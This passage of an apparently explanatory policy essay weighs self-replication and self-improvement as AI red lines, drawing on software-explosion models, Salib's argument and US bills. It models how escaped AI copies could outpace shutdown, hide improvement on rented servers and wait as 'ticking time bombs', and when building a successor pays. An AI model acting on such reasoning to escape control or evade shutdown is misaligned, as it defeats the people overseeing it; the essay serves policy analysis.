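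Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If people found and shut down half of the copies within that time, they would be removing about 7 per cent a day, and the population in the table would stay roughly level. This is only a rough guide, because detecting a copy isn't the same as removing it, and a copy on a machine rented under a false name hasn't intruded on anyone's network.

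No single switch turns off every copy, so people have to disable each one to end the threat. They can shrink it by shutting copies down faster than the copies replace themselves. The first few days matter most, while there are few copies. If copies start and stop at random at the rates in the growing case, there is a 29 per cent chance that a single copy and all its descendants will be shut down. With five copies at the start, the chance is 0.2 per cent, assuming that the shutdowns are independent.

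Eight thousand copies of a model that is good at invoice fraud would be a serious crime problem but not a catastrophe, since the police already deal with large fraud rings. A large number of copies becomes catastrophic if each one can do something very dangerous, such as shutting down part of a power grid, because the copies could do it in many places and nobody could stop them by unplugging one machine. But a model with that ability would be dangerous even as a single copy.

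### More capability

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether self-improvement could keep accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware once AI systems do all the research on AI software. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. It can improve a great deal without new chips. For example, the best image-recognition programs in 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing power needed in 2012 to get the same results.

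They begin with a toy example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

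The general version uses a number $r$, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research anyone has ever done on it) doubles. One doubling of software then takes $1/r$ doublings of cumulative effort. The research needed for each doubling is therefore $2^{1/r}$ times what the previous one needed, but the systems also do research twice as fast as before. Dividing one by the other gives

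$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is 1.2, each takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and if $r$ is 0.7, each takes about 35 per cent more. The table starts with a doubling time of one month, which Eth and Davidson chose as an illustration, and the column for 0.7 is also theirs.

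| Doubling | Days if $r = 0.7$ | Days if $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 27 |
| Third | 55 | 24 |
| Fourth | 74 | 21 |
| Fifth | 100 | 19 |
| All five (32 times better) | About 300 | About 120 |

The gap widens quickly. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about six months if $r$ is 1.2 and about four and a half years if it is 0.7. At 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a little over nine months. That can't happen, so some limit the formula leaves out must eventually slow the improvement.

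Even the slower case isn't very reassuring. Eth and Davidson note that a thirtyfold gain in a year may be close to the current rate of progress, which also relies on better chips and higher spending. They also note that the systems making this gain would already be extremely capable.

Eth and Davidson conclude that $r$ is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. However, the supply of chips was growing too, so some of the gains they attribute to research may have needed more computing power. They discuss two related obstacles: fixed hardware limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model may take months. They reply that better software has also made experiments and training runs cheaper, which is true but does not show that the savings would keep pace.

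*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper by Davidson and Houlden, also models the diminishing returns from adding more researchers in parallel, the size of the initial speed-up, and the distance to the point where software can't get much better. Their model is more realistic as a result, but it is not an independent check on $r$, since Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and others.

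### One server is a poor laboratory

The value of $r$ determines whether doublings speed up or slow down, but not how long the first one takes, which is the harder problem for an escaped model.

Eth and Davidson assume an AI company's hardware. They estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Suppose that a company puts 100,000 copies to work on research and gets its first doubling in a month. If research output is proportional to the number of copies, a thousand escaped copies would need more than eight years for the same doubling. A single copy on one server would need 100,000 months, or more than 8,000 years, so an $r$ of 1.2 would be of little use to it.

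*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* sets a threshold for rapid improvement that allows for a similar scale, so a system could cross it inside a large company and still be unable to improve much on a few rented machines.

An escaped model has some ways around this. It can read published research for free. It may need to improve at only one dangerous skill, which should take less work than improving at everything. It could also generate training data, learn from it, and use what it learned to generate better data. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* calls this last process "recursive learning" and describes it as speculative.

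A model could also escape its developer's control while still running on the developer's servers. The same paper warns of unauthorised internal deployments, in which agents use those servers for work that nobody at the company knows about. Such a model has the hardware for research, but the company can still cut the power. A model on a rented server elsewhere is out of the company's reach but has hardly any hardware.

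Improvement would be harder to notice than copying, because it needs no new machines. The firm renting out the server would see only that its chips were busy, which is normal. The developer couldn't test the improved model, since it wouldn't have the new weights. Rules based on the size of training runs might not help either. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make such size thresholds outdated.

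If somebody found the server in time, stopping the model would be easy, provided there was only one copy. On this route, even one copy might cause a catastrophe if the model gained a dangerous ability before anyone knew it had changed, because governments and companies would have no defence ready.

### Would the model improve itself if it could?

More ability helps with almost any goal, so people who worry about AI risk usually assume that a system able to improve itself will do so. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such a system would have reason not to. A more capable AI is dangerous to anyone whose goals it doesn't share, so an AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger as the humans who built that AI. Salib uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, to mean that a system pursuing goals would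 act as if it feared its successor.

His main example concerns a system that people trained to make paper clips. Training rewarded it whenever it bent metal into the right shape, so it came to value bending metal rather than making paper clips. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The factory's owners would call this an improvement, but it is a disaster for the original system, because a more capable rival now wants the same metal for casting. The original can't simply hand over its own goals, because they are somewhere among billions of learned numbers that neither it nor anyone else can interpret.

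An exact copy has the same weights and therefore the same goals, so an escaped model might readily copy itself but still decline to improve itself.

Salib acknowledges that if a system's goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", even an exact copy is a competitor. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system only for its own actions. A system with such a goal would have a reason to avoid copying itself as well as improving itself, although a rival of equal ability is less dangerous than a superior one. The OpenAI agents that gave up their own runs to help others are some evidence against his expectation, since systems that value only their own success would be unlikely to do that.

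Salib argues that whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that a successor could be dangerous, and giving a successor the right goals. He thinks recognising the danger comes first and controlling the successor's goals comes last. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is risky, few can make AI more capable, and nobody has solved the problem of giving it reliable goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

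Models at Anthropic and OpenAI already do much of the work on their successors. This is a weak test of Salib's prediction, because people told the models to do it and his argument is about systems that act on their own goals.

#### If the model can preserve its goals

Salib accepts that his argument fails for a system that can pass its own goals on to its successor. He doesn't find this very worrying, because if AI systems could easily do this, the problem would be an easy one, and humans would probably solve it soon too.

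That inference assumes that the model and its developers have the same problem, but the model's may be easier. People want a system to respect human values, which are complicated and disputed. An escaped model only has to check that its successor would choose as it does, and it can put thousands of decisions to both versions and compare the answers. Salib could reasonably reply that no set of tests covers every situation the successor will meet, but this shows only that some risk remains.

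Some improvements also barely change a system's goals. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, the software only becomes cheaper to run, and each system is as capable as before. Salib considers faster hardware a relatively low-risk improvement for the same reason, although he thinks a mind running much faster might develop different priorities.

An escaped model may also have little to lose. Suppose that it has a 5 per cent chance of achieving its goals before people shut it down. A more capable successor would have a 60 per cent chance of achieving whatever goals it had, and there is a 20 per cent chance that these would be the original's goals. (All three figures are invented.) If the original gives no value to a successor with other goals, building one raises its chance of success from 5 to 12 per cent. In general, building the successor is worthwhile if

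$$k > \frac{p}{q}$$

where $k$ is the chance that the successor keeps the original's goals, $p$ is the original's chance of success without it, and $q$ is the successor's chance of achieving its own goals. With these figures, the model should take the gamble if $k$ is above about 8 per cent. If its own chance of success were 30 per cent, $k$ would have to be above 50.

Salib's argument therefore works best for a model that is doing well as it is. As people get better at shutting down copies, $p$ falls and the model has less reason not to improve itself. People may still be right to shut down copies, but they shouldn't count on a model they are hunting to hold back for the reason Salib gives.

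### Copies that do research, and copies that wait

The best argument for grouping self-replication with self-improvement is that each could make the other more dangerous. Eth and Davidson's definition of software progress suggests how. They count an improvement in ability as one doubling if it raises the systems' output as much as running twice as many of them would. By this definition, more copies and better copies are interchangeable for research. In a footnote, Salib similarly treats millions of human-level systems working together as a way to simulate superintelligence.

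However, Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

An escaped population would have a further problem, because a copy doing research isn't earning its rent. In the growing case, each copy makes \$50 a day and must make more than \$40 for the population to keep growing, so the copies must spend less than a fifth of their time on research. If they spend a tenth, income falls to \$45 and growth falls from 5 per cent a day to 2.5. The company in the earlier example needed 100,000 copies for a month, or about three million copy-days, to double its software once. Starting from a single copy, the escaped population would take about 18 months to do the same amount of research.

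That is much faster than 8,000 years, but by then about 750,000 copies would be paying roughly \$27 million a day in rent. The population would almost certainly have run out of customers, victims or chips long before that, and an operation of this size would be an international emergency even if none of the copies had done any research. Copies could in principle supply the labour for self-improvement, but not while the outbreak was still small.

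The effect of better software on copying is easier to believe. If the software that runs the model becomes twice as efficient, the running cost falls from \$36 a day to \$18. Growth then rises from 5 to 14 per cent a day, and the population doubles every five days instead of every 14. The model wouldn't have to do the research itself, because people publish improvements of this kind all the time. But cheaper copies are no more capable than expensive ones, so the model would replicate faster without improving itself in the sense that each copy gains ability.

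The danger could also develop slowly, without a huge population of copies or fast research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that escaped agents might be "like ticking time bombs", becoming extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. An escaped model that is fairly harmless today could keep a few copies running and wait. Chips would become cheaper, researchers would publish better training methods, and the model could use both. Here, copying helps the model survive rather than adding labour. Running five copies instead of one reduced the chance of early extinction from 29 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the five cost only \$180 a day to run.

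The strongest causal argument for grouping self-replication with self-improvement seems to be that a model with both abilities could survive long enough to become dangerous. A model that can copy itself but can't improve may remain a nuisance for years, while people can shut down one that can improve but can't copy itself as soon as they find its server.

People can keep the system running instead. The same paper describes thieves who steal a company's software and use it to build more powerful systems without having to recruit talented researchers. The thieves would copy and run the software themselves, so it would only need to be able to do research.

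### Causation or approval?

This causal link has one clear advantage over lack of approval as a reason for grouping the two capabilities, which is that it explains why having both could be more dangerous than the sum of having each. Lack of approval applies equally to a harmless extra copy and to a model that is learning to build weapons. The causal link also covers cases where everyone involved may have approved the work, such as a company running 100,000 copies of a model on research into the next one. That company is combining copies with improvement on far better hardware than any escaped model would have.

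But the link depends on facts that nobody has established. An escaped model would have to survive, find enough hardware or good enough published methods, and act on the opportunity despite the risk that Salib describes. If it fails at any of these, its copies don't become more capable. The approval criterion needs none of these assumptions, because it depends only on whether humans permitted the act.

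The causal reason also has trouble excluding other acts, as the approval criterion did with the break-in at Hugging Face. Money, stolen credentials and access to chips would help an escaped model both copy and improve itself. If everything that contributes to the process belongs in the group, then theft and fraud belong there too.

If copying and improving are dangerous because of what they do together, a regulator should worry most about a system that can do both and could escape. The obvious requirement is strong security around any model that can do AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends something close to this for its second threshold. The Beijing clause instead forbids a system to copy *or* improve itself without approval, so it also applies to a model that can copy itself but cannot do AI research.

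The lack of human approval explains even less about the danger of the escaped model than it seems to. Suppose the developer's chief executive hears about the escape and signs a document permitting the model to make up to 10,000 copies of itself and train a successor. The copies would then have approval from someone who had the authority to refuse it before the model escaped, but they would be as hard to find and shut down as before.

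## OpenAI's thresholds and two US bills: rules built on other criteria

Permission from the chief executive would not change how many copies of the escaped model there were or what each could do. A rule based on those facts, or on how fast AI is improving, would apply in the same way whether or not anyone had approved. OpenAI's safety framework and two proposals in the US Congress contain rules of this kind. Each has to specify how an inspector would recognise a violation, which the Beijing clause leaves open.

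### OpenAI's limit on the speed of progress

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. If a model reaches it, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. A model can reach the threshold by being a "superhuman research scientist agent". It also qualifies if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of one fifth, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

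Neither test depends on approval. A company reaches the threshold if its models make progress five times as fast as before, even if people at the company approve every code change and training run. If the Beijing clause is a rule about conduct, it permits the same research programme.

OpenAI's speed test can be applied to METR's November estimate for Anthropic, although OpenAI's threshold doesn't bind Anthropic. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, a gain that used to take 20 weeks takes about ten and a half. At 2.8 times, the top of METR's confidence interval, it takes about seven. The comparison is rough because METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), and progress may already have sped up during that time. Still, the estimate is well below the fivefold speedup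 in OpenAI's threshold.

A lower limit would be harder to apply. A 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, measured as a roughly thousandfold gain in effective compute. METR measured benchmark scores, so its figures can't be compared directly with that threshold. But they vary so much with the method of analysis that, if a regulator applied a twofold limit to them, the choice of method would determine whether the company had crossed it.

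The speed test also detects acceleration late. If "several months" means three, a company producing a generation every four weeks would make about three generational improvements before it met the test, which is more progress than it would have made in a year at the 2024 pace. OpenAI accordingly calls this a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent a leading one. The leading indicator could provide an earlier warning, but how to measure it is much less clear, because whether an agent counts as superhuman depends on which part of research one tests. Anthropic's agents did far better than two researchers on the problem of weak supervision, yet its models rarely improved on researchers' good decisions about what to try next.

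OpenAI has no comparable threshold for self-replication, which the same revision left as an area for further research. The speed test does not cover self-replication, because a model that secretly copied itself to a rented server would not make OpenAI's research faster. The test would also miss a hidden model that slowly got better at one dangerous skill, for the same reason.

### A ban on capabilities

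Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban superintelligence outright. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later. Both bills went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the proposal as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bills will lapse in January unless the present Congress passes them, and Casar has called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress.

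Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The later version, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity. An AI system exactly as good as people at everything would have met the first half of the old definition but not the first half of the new one. The difference matters because such a system could do AI research.

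The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, these include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

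This resembles the reading of the Beijing clause as a ban on ability, and has the same difficulty with models that already exist. The sponsors claim in their press release that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that by this account the bill would outlaw what the leading companies have now. That is a fair point about the press release, but less clearly about the bill. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked entirely alone, so a court might decide that today's models help with AI research without automating it. The court would then have to decide whether METR's near doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, which Reason accepts is debatable. The term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the bill, without a definition. Researchers would want to know what these words mean before starting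 work, because recklessly breaking some of the provisions could lead to up to 20 years in prison.

A ban on traits treats a copy the same as the original. Every copy of an illegal model is also illegal, and anyone who knowingly keeps one breaks the ban on possession, no matter who started the copying. But a copy of a model with none of the six traits also has none of them, even if it sits secretly on a stranger's server. So unless the sixth trait is the ability to self-replicate, the ban would not cover unapproved copying by an otherwise legal model.

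#### The pause and the approval that ends it

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard reports that a system would generally count as advanced if its training took at least $10^{25}$ computing operations, a figure the department could adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. If the model was large enough, the engineer whose agent retrains its model every Sunday would have to stop, even though she had given the agent permission.

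Training computation is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to which models can copy themselves. The smallest models that succeeded in the tests by Pan and colleagues had about 14 billion weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. If developers trained such a model on 20 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the total would be

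$$6 \times (14 \times 10^{9}) \times (20 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{24}$$

This is about a sixth of the limit, so the pause wouldn't apply to the model.

Roll Call reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment. This is more definite than "human approval" because it specifies who approves and when. But a company may do dangerous research with a model it never releases. Of 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public deployment. Approval before release would come too late for those internal models. The ban on precursor traits covers internal use, but only of models that have one of the traits.

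### A ban that an agency can lift

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to the approval criterion. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on recursive self-improvement and on models that independently alter their main goals or their containment and shutdown mechanisms. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The agency would also license model training and deployment, and anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal penalties.

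Under this plan, a company would need the agency's permission for a programme of recursive self-improvement even if its directors had agreed to it and its engineers understood every step. This would guard against a director who knowingly approves a dangerous training run to stay ahead of a competitor, provided that the agency isn't under the same pressure.

Khanna's plan groups self-improvement with changes in a system's goals and shutdown controls. The argument about what people accepted supports this grouping at least as well as the one in the Beijing clause. The plan treats copying mainly as a security problem. The agency would set controls to stop models escaping from laboratories and roaming the internet. These controls would apply to a copy on an unknown server but not to another copy in a company's cloud service. Escape seems a better target than copying in general, because escaped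 copies are hard to shut down.

Two other texts in Congress group self-replication differently. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) calls for research on controlling AI systems' ability to develop self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication or goals of their own. A Senate bill on congress.wiki lists self-replication with weapons potential and scheming among the test findings that a federal department should report. In both, self-replication is a warning sign about what a system might do, and neither passage specifies that it must happen without human approval.

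How much current research Khanna's ban would cover depends on what counts as self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* says the ban targets AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input". In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna describes AI that "can train itself" and says nobody can build it yet. He also supports the Sanders and Casar bill, whose sponsors say that models can already automate AI research. Both claims could be true if automating research does not amount to self-training, but then a law against self-training would not cover most of the work that worries Anthropic and OpenAI.

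Casar similarly told reporters that his bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The Orlando Advocate quotes him on AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". These descriptions depend on whether humans help with the work, not on whether they approve it. A company could stay outside such a definition by having a person contribute a little to each new model. If any human contribution were enough, the definition would also exclude the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads under supervision at Anthropic.

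### Can people agree on a threshold?

One critic objects that the ban on self-replication, which the Global Call gives as an example, contains no threshold. Models get steadily better at tests of copying, and the critic sees no natural point at which they become unacceptable. The critic argues that a red line needs such a point so that everyone can recognise when a system has crossed it and governments can respond drastically. Without one, in the critic's view, the campaign could just as well declare a red line against AI systems that communicate anything inaccurate.

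A defender of the campaign replies that people can agree on a threshold where no natural one exists. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations set a maximum probability of catastrophe. A limit ten times higher or lower would still have been useful, because designers and inspectors would have had a number to work to. The defender would leave the details of AI thresholds to a technical body rather than a treaty, so that they could be updated as the science improved.

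An arbitrary number can still be useful, as speed limits are. Drivers and police officers agree on what a kilometre per hour is, but two laboratories can get very different results when they test self-replication, as OpenAI and the Fudan researchers did. An agreed limit would therefore need an agreed test, including the agent program, the computer and the help the model gets.

It would also need enough trials. Suppose the limit is success in half of all attempts, and a model's true success rate is 40 per cent. In ten trials, the number used in both Fudan studies, the model would succeed more than five times, and so appear to exceed the limit, in about one test in six. With 100 trials, this would happen in about 2 per cent of tests. A technical body could settle all of this, but it would have to do more than set the limit.

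The objection is weaker against a rule about conduct. Ability comes in degrees, but an inspector can check whether anyone approved a given copy, and the threshold can be a single unapproved copy. This is an advantage of the approval criterion, but it depends on the approval being clear and on somebody finding the copy. A test of ability doesn't depend on finding a copy, because developers can run it before any violation happens.

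The advantage mostly disappears for self-improvement. A change to a training program might make the next model a tenth of a per cent better, which would not justify a national emergency. The Global Call exempts small improvements, but someone would have to decide how small they must be. An inspector would therefore need a measure of capability to tell which changes required approval.

### What AI researchers thought of red lines

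In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited to discuss automated AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

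Twenty of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This isn't an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. The interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who have written about a risk are probably more likely to take it seriously, although the interviewers also looked for people with contrary views. The first author alone devised the categories for analysing the answers, and a Claude model helped sort participants into them for the charts.

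Participants in 18 interviews gave as a reason that automated AI research would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Both concerns apply even with human approval. The second is closer to OpenAI's speed threshold than to the Beijing clause.

The participants were divided over red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them, including what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself.

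The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill before Congress, illustrates this problem. Two representatives introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It would require companies to be able to shut down systems that cost more than \$100 million in computing to train and earned at least \$500 million in the previous year. An accountant could check both figures. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. The break-in began during a test, and most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had not released. The income of an escaped copy that paid for its computing through fraud also wouldn't appear in any company's revenue figures.

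Participants also worried about timing, because a limit could block useful research if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This defends them better than it may seem to, because a crude rule is hard to argue your way around, and the people who most need restraining may be the best at explaining why a subtle rule doesn't apply to them.

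Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would increase transparency by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, track the relevant capabilities. The Office of Rep. Whitesides, one of its sponsors, describes it as a way to learn "who is actually training and improving these models". Such reports would not stop anything by themselves, but an agency that had to approve self-improvement would need the same information.

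The interviewers had an optional question about a treaty that would ban AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves, and they raised the Beijing clause when it was relevant. They published no separate result for that question. The study is therefore evidence about how researchers see automated AI research and red lines, but not about whether they would group self-improvement with self-replication.

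### Approval, capability and speed

A regulator can use more than one criterion. Khanna's plan uses a capability, self-improvement, to determine which activities need permission, and an agency's approval to determine whether a company may go ahead. Approval here is a procedure for activities that lawmakers have already picked out as dangerous, so it needn't be the reason for grouping them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* combines capability with speed in its threshold for rapid improvement.

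The table compares how each of the three criteria would work alone. It treats approval as a rule about conduct, because a ban on the ability itself would be a capability rule.

| Criterion | What it catches | What it misses | What an inspector can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A secret copy or an unauthorised training run, even if progress is slow | Approved research that becomes dangerous | Whether a permission exists and what it covers, but not easily whether the approver understood it |
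| Capability | A model with a dangerous ability, whoever approved it | Unapproved copying by a model below the limit | Scores on an agreed test, or training computation as a rough substitute |
| Speed | Rapid improvement, even with full approval | Copying, and slow or hidden improvement | The time between comparable gains, though only after a delay and with uncertainty about how much AI contributed |
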